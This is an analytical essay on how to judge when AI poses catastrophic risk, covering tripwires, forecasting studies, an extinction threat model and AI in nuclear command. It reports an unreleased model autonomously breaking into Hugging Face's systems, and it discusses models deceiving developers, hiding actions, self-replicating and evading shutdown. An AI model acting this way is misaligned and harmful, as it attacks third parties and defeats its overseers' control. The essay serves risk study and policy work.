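# Indicators and thresholds for judging when AI poses serious catastrophic risk

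## What is a serious catastrophic risk from AI, and what could show that it has arrived?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on a scale far beyond ordinary accidents. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about how large the danger is. In *p(doom)*, an essay on the half-joking shorthand for the probability that everybody dies, the AI critic Gary Marcus mentions one estimate near 100 percent, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and one of 19 percent, from the researcher Katja Grace, who added that she might change it the next day. Marcus is not very worried about extinction any time soon, but he complains that much of his field does not want to discuss the subject at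 all.

People who disagree this much about the size of a danger can still try to agree in advance on what would show it, and four signs are candidates. A nuclear-armed state might give AI a role in detecting an attack, or in advising on or ordering the response. An AI model might give real help to someone trying to make a weapon that causes mass casualties. People might lose control of AI systems and no longer be able to reliably direct, correct or stop them. And AI might persuade people more effectively or at lower cost than human persuaders do, across a whole population.

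### How large a harm counts as catastrophic?

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them: a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion both come to an expected loss of $1 billion. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, works with a pair of this kind. He looked for AI capabilities that carry either a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, and he put no number on either word. (Karnofsky wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He discloses in it that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

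Other cutoffs for catastrophic risk vary widely, and the lowest one discussed here is set by law. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. An earlier version of the bill set the number at 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

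OpenAI uses two cutoffs. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses roughly the Californian figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own older safety policy, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave an economic figure of the same order but referred only to "many individuals". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, so the figures may change again.

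Forecasters and commentators tend instead to define catastrophe by the share of humanity killed. Marcus calls an incident a catastrophe if it kills at least one percent of the population, which for the whole world would be about 80 million people. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist describes a forecasting project that set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, asked about the most extreme case, extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people alive at some time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause.

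Two past events that did not involve AI show how much these thresholds differ. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, according to a figure Karnofsky cites. That is ten times California's cutoff, equal to Karnofsky's lower cutoff, and a small fraction of what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires. Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars, more than every monetary cutoff, but by Marcus's count it killed about one person in 1,000, a tenth of what his definition requires. A five percent estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as a catastrophe.

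Some harms fit none of these scales well. Marcus points out that a catastrophe need not involve mass death, and Karnofsky admits that he cannot easily put a price on the systematic manipulation of an election. The Californian definition leaves out such cases, including mass political persuasion. It covers only harm that arises when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or when it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would seem to include most of what the United States might do with AI in its nuclear command.

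### The basic terms, in one example

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm. In one that Karnofsky describes, an AI model guides a novice through making a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to use it. A model that advised as well as a human expert would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model, including people who want to make such a weapon but don't know how. The novice would still have to get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the weapon.

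An *indicator* is something observable that should change one's estimate of the risk. One example is *uplift*, which is how much better people do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making a weapon, let half of them use an AI model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and compare the results. The more uplift they find, the more the estimate should change, so an indicator can be useful without a cutoff.

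An *evaluation* is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Most are far easier than the dangerous task itself, such as having the model answer written questions about pathogens. Karnofsky proposes designing them around a *limit evaluation*, the hardest test of a dangerous capability that anyone could in principle run. For biological weapons, the model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. A model that fails the easier tests will presumably fail the limit evaluation too, which is reassuring, but passing them leaves open whether it would pass the limit evaluation.

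A *threshold* is the level of an indicator at which people should treat the risk as serious and respond in a way decided in advance. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for weapons if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a *capability threshold* because it describes something a model can do. A *risk threshold* would be a probability of harm of a given size, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

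A *tripwire* is a capability threshold with a commitment attached in advance. Karnofsky worked through the weapon example earlier, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In that example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it, or else delay the model. *Safeguards* are measures that keep a dangerous capability from being used or from doing harm. One is training a model to refuse requests for such help. Another is guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who holds them can undo the refusal training.

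A *red line* forbids a use or behaviour of AI outright. In the example, a red line might forbid anyone to release a model with this ability, however good the safeguards, whereas a tripwire permits release once the safeguards are in place. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts that a group of international scientists suggested a red line in 2024 under which AI must not be able to make itself or any other AI more capable unless people expressly approve the work and take part in it. The term is used loosely, though. A summary of a talk by the policy researcher Chris Painter, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, refers to the capability limits in company policies as "conditional red lines", although they are tripwires in the vocabulary above.

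A threshold can be based on general capability rather than a threat model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Whenever a model is about to pass a limit, its company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and a better score suggests a more capable model. The score does not indicate any particular harm, so it would be hard to tell from the score alone which safeguards are adequate.

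### Four kinds of indicator

Indicators differ in where one has to look for them.

*Capability* indicators concern what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

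*Tendency* indicators concern what a model does when it has room to choose. A model that can deceive its developer may do so often or never. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a requirement for stronger evidence during training that models behave as intended, which is evidence about tendencies. SB 53 also includes a tendency indicator. Developers must report when a model uses deception to subvert their controls, outside any test designed to bring that out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

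*Institutional use* concerns what people hand over to AI, and the model itself may be unremarkable. Marcus writes that he worries more about "the overapplication of mediocre AI", such as language models running military strategy, than about machines clever enough to catch their own mistakes.

*Realised harm* is harm that has already happened, such as deaths, damage, stolen money and hacked systems. McCaslin and colleagues sorted their forecasting questions under headings close to the four used here: acceleration of AI; alignment (whether AI does what people intend); social, political and economic change; and AI harms.

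The nuclear sign belongs with institutional use. Nuclear command is the arrangement of people, sensors and procedures through which a state decides whether to launch, and it changes when a government changes it. A government could put a five-year-old model between the radar and the president, and the danger would rise on a day when no laboratory had released anything. Conversely, a very capable new model adds nothing to this particular danger if every nuclear state keeps it out of the chain. No test of the model itself would register the difference. (Company policies do mention nuclear weapons, but they mean help with building one.)

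Most company thresholds, by contrast, describe capabilities. All six of Karnofsky's candidate tripwires do. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one concerns persuasion and one concerns the automation of AI research. Even OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend largely on whether a model *could* reliably evade detection. This is likely because a developer can test its own model before release and hold it back if the result is bad, but it cannot see what a military's general staff is doing and has no authority over it. So even if every developer kept every commitment, the world could still miss the nuclear sign.

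Persuasion and loss of control each fall under more than one kind of indicator. OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the best way to deal with manipulation and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release, which shifts the indicator from capability towards use and harm.

### Possible, likely, and too late

A capability indicator shows that a harm is possible. Whether it is likely depends on much else. For a single would-be attacker in the weapon example, a rough sum is:

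chance of success = chance of getting the model's help despite safeguards × chance of getting the materials × chance of succeeding with both

With invented figures of one in ten, one in five and one in four, the attacker succeeds one time in 200. If better safeguards cut the first figure to one in 100, the attacker succeeds one time in 2,000, even though the model's capability has not changed. The overall risk also depends on how many such attackers there are. Karnofsky similarly writes that "No AI risk is only about AI", since tighter control over the sale of synthetic DNA, for example, could reduce the danger from a model that had crossed the tripwire.

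A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may still have that capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users in the real world may find methods that the evaluators never tried. OpenAI accepts this and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because the company could not rule the possibility out. A crossed threshold can therefore mean only that the model might have the capability. A model's tendencies and actual incidents are better evidence of how likely harm is. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach fell far short of most of the cutoffs above, but it is evidence of how such systems behave as well as what they can do.

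One option is to wait for the harm itself, which is the evidence sceptics find hardest to dismiss. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight skilled forecasters which future events would be most informative about the risk of extinction, and large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response ranked highest. Waiting is reasonable for some harms. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early losses would push banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and they could greatly reduce the problem before the damage became too great.

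That works because fraud happens in small incidents and people can recover between them. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear exchange may come without a smaller incident first. OpenAI includes "immediate or irreversible" harm among its five tests for which capabilities to track, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Waiting for proof fails when harm is irreversible, because the event that would prove the danger is the one everyone wanted to prevent. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has a one percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), so a decade without a disaster does little to distinguish a one percent yearly risk from no risk.

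## Why watch these signs and not others?

Waiting for a disaster is a poor way to learn about the worst harms, so people have to choose earlier signs to watch, and there are more candidates than anyone could follow. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project in which the organisers and 22 participants came up with about 250 possible signs. The ones they went on to examine included a war over Taiwan, faster growth of the American economy and the share of technology companies in the American stock market.

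Different methods of choosing a short list favour different signs. One can start with something an AI model could do and work out what harm would follow, start with the harm and work out what it would require, or ask forecasters which pieces of news would change their estimates most.

### Forwards from what a model could do

Karnofsky arrived at his six candidate tripwires by reasoning forwards, and set five criteria for them. A tripwire has to connect to a plausible threat model, so that releasing a model with the capability, without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces. The potential damage has to be very high, on the order of the $10 billion and $100 billion cutoffs described earlier. The safeguards have to be hard to put in place. The description has to be specific enough to design a limit evaluation from. And the capability has to be one that might emerge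 fairly soon.

The criterion about safeguards picks out dangers that call for early notice, which are not always the largest ones. Karnofsky reasons that a developer can apply an easy fix as soon as a risk seems at all plausible, without making an elaborate commitment in advance. Other safeguards, such as refusals that users can't get around or a way to detect a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes, take long preparation and perhaps new inventions, so a developer needs warning.

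To judge what might come soon, Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that some people already have. He imagines a model as a remote worker who can talk, plan, write code and use the internet but can't handle anything physical. Then he asks what would happen if a developer could copy such an expert many times and rent the copies out.

| Capability | What could go wrong | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
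| Advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert would | Many more people could carry out an attack, with damage in the trillions of dollars | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Raising a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of a top team in 2023 | More states could secretly build weapons worse than natural pandemics | People with second-tier expertise attempt work that normally takes top experts |
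| Raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on power and water plants, theft of secrets and of model weights | Hackers of that middling level use the model against partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws | More flaws than defenders can patch, perhaps costing tens of billions of dollars a year | Specialists see how much faster they find flaws with the model |
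| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect | Those willing to break the rules on using AI gain an advantage in elections | Persuasion experts try to beat the known cost of changing a vote |
| Doing the work of a leading AI research team at similar cost, or greatly speeding up AI progress | Other dangers arrive too fast for safeguards | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers track the pace of progress |

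Only the two weapons tripwires comfortably meet the damage criterion, because Covid-19 shows how much a pandemic can cost. Karnofsky concedes that the case for both cyber tripwires is probably weaker, since the yearly damage from major cyberattacks seems to have been falling and AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He can't put a figure on the damage from manipulating an election, and he calls the worst consequences of automated AI research "speculative and highly debatable". For four of the six tripwires, then, the claim of very high damage is a judgement. He made these judgements after talking to subject experts, the American and British AI safety institutes, and staff at the companies that would have to keep the commitments, so company staff had some part in choosing them. He notes that none of the underlying threat modelling had yet led to an in-depth public report.

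Karnofsky also uses the tripwire for AI research in place of several others, for two reasons. First, a top research team has at most a few hundred people, and a model that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, which could speed up progress in every other dangerous field at once. Second, he expects models to get good at AI research before robotics or surveillance research, because developers want that skill most and can test it quickly.

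Karnofsky's timing was good in at least one case, as OpenAI's Astra met a closely related threshold less than two years after he published. The greater weakness of reasoning forwards is that it finds only the dangers somebody has imagined, and in this case only those that come from a model's abilities. Karnofsky himself calls for a wider survey of threats.

### Backwards from extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study he did with an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the species. They examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try.

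They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions would not hit everyone, because people live in too many places. The fires would put up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

They were more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

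The team thought people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

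Karnofsky's tripwires mark the point at which great harm becomes possible, whereas the absence of any one of these four necessary conditions rules the harm out. If each condition had an independent one in ten chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be one in 10,000. They are probably not independent, because an AI that can deceive and persuade people would also find it easier to get hold of a chemical plant. Even so, the most reassuring condition to watch is the one that looks furthest away. This is probably survival without people, which would take power stations and factories that robots can run and repair. Karnofsky's list would give no direct warning of this, because he sets physical work aside.

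On one view, the event to watch for is loss of control rather than extinction, which is only one of the things that might follow. People who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI, or a group of people using one, might likewise need only enough force to make resistance look pointless. After that it could take as long as it liked, and it could order some people to kill others.

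A defender of the study can answer that this changes the question, since the team asked only about extinction, and that seizing a government does not make a warhead any deadlier. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't help much, because a ruler with unlimited time doesn't have to rely on warheads alone. A better reply is that critics should name a method, since even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools, and nobody can watch for a method they haven't thought of. However, the team itself chose the three methods that the study examines.

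If losing control of AI is enough for a catastrophe, fewer conditions are necessary. An AI that rules over people can have them run the power stations, so it doesn't need to be able to manage without them. Anyone waiting for self-sufficient robots as the warning sign would then feel safe for too long.

Starting from extinction also removes nuclear war from the list, although Vermeer calls it cataclysmic and it would pass most of the other cutoffs in use. It draws attention to signs outside AI as well. An unexplained rise in emissions of the powerful greenhouse gases, for example, would be worth noticing whatever AI models could do at the time. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on those gases and better disease surveillance.

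### What would change a forecaster's mind?

Both methods depend on someone's account of how things could go wrong. A third method measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from a sign. A sign has a high *value of information* if it has a fair chance of appearing and knowing whether it appeared would change the forecast substantially.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and gives a sign a 10 percent chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 5.5 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.5 percent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, has to equal her current estimate (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1). If it were more than 1 percent, she would have reason to raise her estimate today.

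To turn this into a single number, Rosenberg and colleagues use a common way of scoring forecasts, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The value of information is the improvement in her score that she can expect from learning whether the sign appeared:

value of information = P(sign) × D(risk if it appears, risk now) + P(no sign) × D(risk if it doesn't, risk now)

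D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here D measures how much a forecaster loses, on average, by sticking to the estimate q when the right one is p. With base-10 logarithms, D is about 0.0216 if the sign appears and 0.0007 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities, 10 and 90 percent, gives a value of about 0.0028. To put that number in context, the forecasting researchers divide it by the value of being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For a 1 percent risk, that maximum is about 0.0243, so the sign would give her about 11 percent of it.

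A more frightening sign can be less useful to watch for. If a sign would raise her estimate to 50 percent but has only one chance in 1,000 of appearing, the same calculation gives about 3 percent of the maximum, because she will almost certainly learn nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to look for good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction, and asked most of them to describe a series of increasingly strong warning signs on the way to human extinction by 2100. They used the answers to write 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

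The top-ranked question, on large-scale deaths from AI, averaged 6.34 percent of the maximum score. A question on "administrative disempowerment" by 2030 came second, at 3.55 percent. This would happen, for example, if AI systems in some country froze assets belonging to at least 1 percent of the people for more than a year, or kept at least 5 percent of adults from voting in a national election. A question on revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, came third, at 1.68 percent.

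The researchers compared 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than the best of the ten, which scored 0.28 percent. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the others (p = .025, so chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

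The ninefold advantage is less impressive than it seems. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had picked these for what they might reveal about extinction. The interview questions were written for that purpose, and their writers adjusted the cutoffs to make the answers more informative. With only eight forecasters, one unusual person can change an average a good deal, and they made some of these forecasts in a minute or less. McCaslin and colleagues have since put four of the most informative questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where many more people can answer them.

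The measure also leaves out timing. A weaker sign that appears five years before any mass deaths could be far more useful to anyone who has to act on it.

### Why the two camps wanted different signs

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether signs like these could settle the argument about AI. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The two groups debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned participants'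 fell from 25 to 20 percent.

Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. That may be why learning about so many popular signs of progress had no value for the median member of either camp. These signs included whether American economic growth would average 4 percent, whether AI would write hit apps and published review articles by itself, and whether the government would require testing before release.

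The camps differed over what a very capable AI would do. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, many things would have to go wrong one after another, and AI systems would probably not seek power by default. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments, so they wanted evidence of either a technology that could kill everyone or an AI actually misbehaving. One of their best questions was whether, by 2030, top superforecasters would be at least 90 percent confident that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100. Another was whether an AI would swing a democratic election on its own initiative.

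The concerned participants believed that a very capable AI is dangerous unless people solve alignment, so they mostly looked for news about alignment. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to 2 percent. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, because sceptics never expected the problem to kill anybody.

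Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, while the concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would learn nothing if they did, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, of all the questions due by 2030, this question was the most likely to drive the camps further apart.

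Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about the sceptics' distrust of theory. One argued that people concerned about AI risk need a theory because they have to explain the break with history they predict, while sceptics can point out that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against the argument. The reply has some merit, but those records come mostly from questions that closed within two years, and nobody has shown that the skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

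METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The question that did most to bring the sceptics and the concerned participants together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and examined the middle pair in detail, giving them the aliases Blake and Yael.

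| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the evaluators reach this conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | |

If the evaluators did reach that conclusion, Blake and Yael would end up further apart. They would come closer only if 2030 arrived without it, because Yael would relax a little. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected narrowing at about 1.2 points out of 22.7. (A plain average of the two gaps, using a shared chance of 22 percent, gives about 1.0.)

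Blake's view is unusually hard to change. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent after such a conclusion, but saw only a 1 percent chance of it being reached. Some of the concerned would worry less, because the conclusion would mean evaluators had caught a dangerous model in time.

A sign that is unlikely to appear can still be worth watching. Rosenberg and colleagues list "red flags", improbable events that would sharply raise estimates of the risk if they happened. One is a pair of AI disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times as bad. The median sceptic gave this a chance of about one in 400, and would raise their risk estimate to 1.3 percent if it happened. Its value of information is tiny. That measure is a good guide to which questions deserve a forecaster's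 time, but a watch list should also take into account what each sign costs to monitor, and people would notice 10,000 deaths without an expensive monitoring programme.

### Did the events of 2026 meet either test?

Two of these questions closely resemble events from 2026, so their exact terms matter. One is the "power-seeking behavior warning shot", which ranked fourth, at 1.59 percent, in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison. The answer is yes if, by 2050, an AI that cost more than $5 million shows power-seeking behaviour and developers then have to try to disable or destroy it. Rosenberg and colleagues used a version with a cost of at least $10 million and a deadline of 2030. In that version, a single instance is enough, and the behaviours that count include taking a large amount of computing power, opening a bank account, manipulating people, spreading itself and hacking, as long as the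 AI acts autonomously.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by an unreleased OpenAI model seems to fit the part about behaviour, and a leading model presumably costs far more than either sum. The part about the response is harder to judge. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training, but a pause leaves the model's weights intact, and only a generous reading would count it as an attempt to disable or destroy the model. Based on the pause alone, this sign is half met, and a strict judge would say it is not met.

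The METR question has a stricter test. An evaluator has to conclude, from evidence gathered in real conditions or a close simulation of them, that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating without human help, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild". The incident does not meet this test because a break-in shows that a model can hack, but not whether it could copy itself or keep itself running against its developer's wishes. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

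Rosenberg and colleagues were aware that people can read this kind of wording differently. If a question says that an AI will resist shutdown, someone who already expects danger may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless event that only technically fits the words. One sceptic said of the METR question that a model might have all three abilities but only barely. The two groups may therefore have been forecasting their reactions to different events, and their forecasts are a poor guide to how either would react to the break-in at Hugging Face.

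### Which of the four signs has the best case?

Help with mass-casualty weapons is the sign with the broadest support. Two of Karnofsky's tripwires concern it, and they have the clearest estimates of damage. Engineered disease is one of the two routes to extinction that Vermeer's team thought possible, and lethal technology ranked second among the sceptics' questions.

Forecasters rate loss of control highly as a sign to watch, and if the Rotterdam example is a fair guide, it matters more than any particular means of killing. Karnofsky has no separate tripwire for it. He lists evading oversight among further possibilities and relies on AI research as an early warning.

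The case for watching persuasion is weaker. Karnofsky includes it among his tripwires, but Vermeer's team treats it only as something an AI would need to do worse things. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophic risk to at least 1 percent if an AI swung an election by itself, but gave such an event well under a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030.

None of the three methods identifies AI in nuclear command as a sign to watch. Karnofsky looked only at what models can do, and the extinction test is too strict to include nuclear war. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a declared war between major powers, which would raise the median concerned participant's estimate from 25 to 40 percent, but not about AI's role in a decision to launch. The argument for watching nuclear command has to rest on the size of the harm and on the fact that the danger can grow without any new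 model. That argument is reasonable, but it lacks the kind of support that the other signs have.

### Would any sign make people agree?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI. In his account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. People who see smoke coming under a door often stay seated if everyone around them does, because they don't want to look foolish. He expected that some people would find each new AI achievement alarming and others would explain it away, and that there would be no moment when everyone knew it was respectable to worry.

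The forecasting studies give him considerable support. The sceptics barely changed their minds after eight weeks of paid, courteous argument. Each camp would defer mainly to people who already agree with it. The best sign that can be checked by 2030 would close about a twentieth of the gap between the camps, and even that depends mostly on the sign not appearing.

The small expected convergence is partly a matter of arithmetic, though. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. If both camps already thought that a particular sign was likely and would bring them together, their estimates would already be closer. A small expected convergence therefore doesn't show that people would dismiss an alarming sign if it appeared. Nearly everyone in the project agreed that finding models that copy themselves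 and evade shutdown would be bad news, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one sign at a time, so we can't tell from the answers how several together would change people's estimates.

Real events also changed people's estimates. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered theirs during the project, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. That counts against Yudkowsky, who thought this kind of shift in what is respectable would not come in time. Concerned participants had often said that new policies would hardly change their minds, so people seem to be unreliable judges of what will persuade them, which casts some doubt on the studies.

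Sceptics and concerned participants may not need to agree on the size of the risk to sign the same if-then commitment. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant a 40 percent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, so much of their disagreement is about timing. Several sceptics said that even their own low estimates were too high for comfort, and one wrote that the right policy would be the same whether the chance of losing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

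## What changes in nuclear command would show that AI has raised the risk of nuclear war?

Most military uses of AI are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will cause one soon, because they can't yet compete on cost with existing weapons of mass destruction. They think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has much more potential to cause one. The warheads already exist, so AI would only have to make someone more likely to use them.

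### From the sensor to the order

The details of nuclear command, or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in full, differ between countries, but the process has five steps.

*Sensors.* Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and radars on the ground detect the missile once it rises above their horizon. AI could pick out fainter signals and might be better at telling a missile from a sunlit cloud. Outsiders can see the satellites and radars, and often the contracts for them, but not what the software does with the data.

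Nuclear states deter an attack by keeping some weapons hidden, mostly on submarines or mobile land launchers. If AI could combine satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals well enough to find these weapons, their owner could no longer be sure of being able to strike back, and would have a reason to launch early in a crisis. The owner would have the same reason if it only believed that a rival could do this. A worried government might build more warheads, send more submarines to sea, or announce that it will launch on warning of an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. Outsiders can observe all of these steps, although a government might take them for reasons unrelated to AI.

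Early-warning computers combine sensor reports and raise an alarm. An AI system could do this faster and with fewer mistakes, but an intruder might feed it false data or shut it down, and better AI hacking tools would make that easier. Outsiders would learn of an intrusion only if the government or the intruder revealed it, and both usually have reasons to keep it secret.

When a warning system reports an attack, officers assess whether the alarm is real, what is coming and where it is heading. AI could give them a probability that the attack is real, or a written summary of the evidence. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which is called automation bias. Signs of this might include smaller crews, or a published procedure that requires officers to accept the AI's output.

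One protection against error is a rule that two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, must agree. Suppose each gives a false reading on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day only one day in a million. But if the same AI model interprets both, a single flaw could make both readings wrong, and the rate of joint errors could rise towards one day in 1,000.

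The leader and a few advisers decide whether and how to respond to an apparent attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for checking an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. AI could rank the options, predict the enemy's reaction or recommend a launch. At the extreme, a government could delegate launch authority to a machine under conditions set in advance. The government might announce this, because a threat of automatic retaliation deters only people who know about it, but AI advice to a leader would leave no such public evidence.

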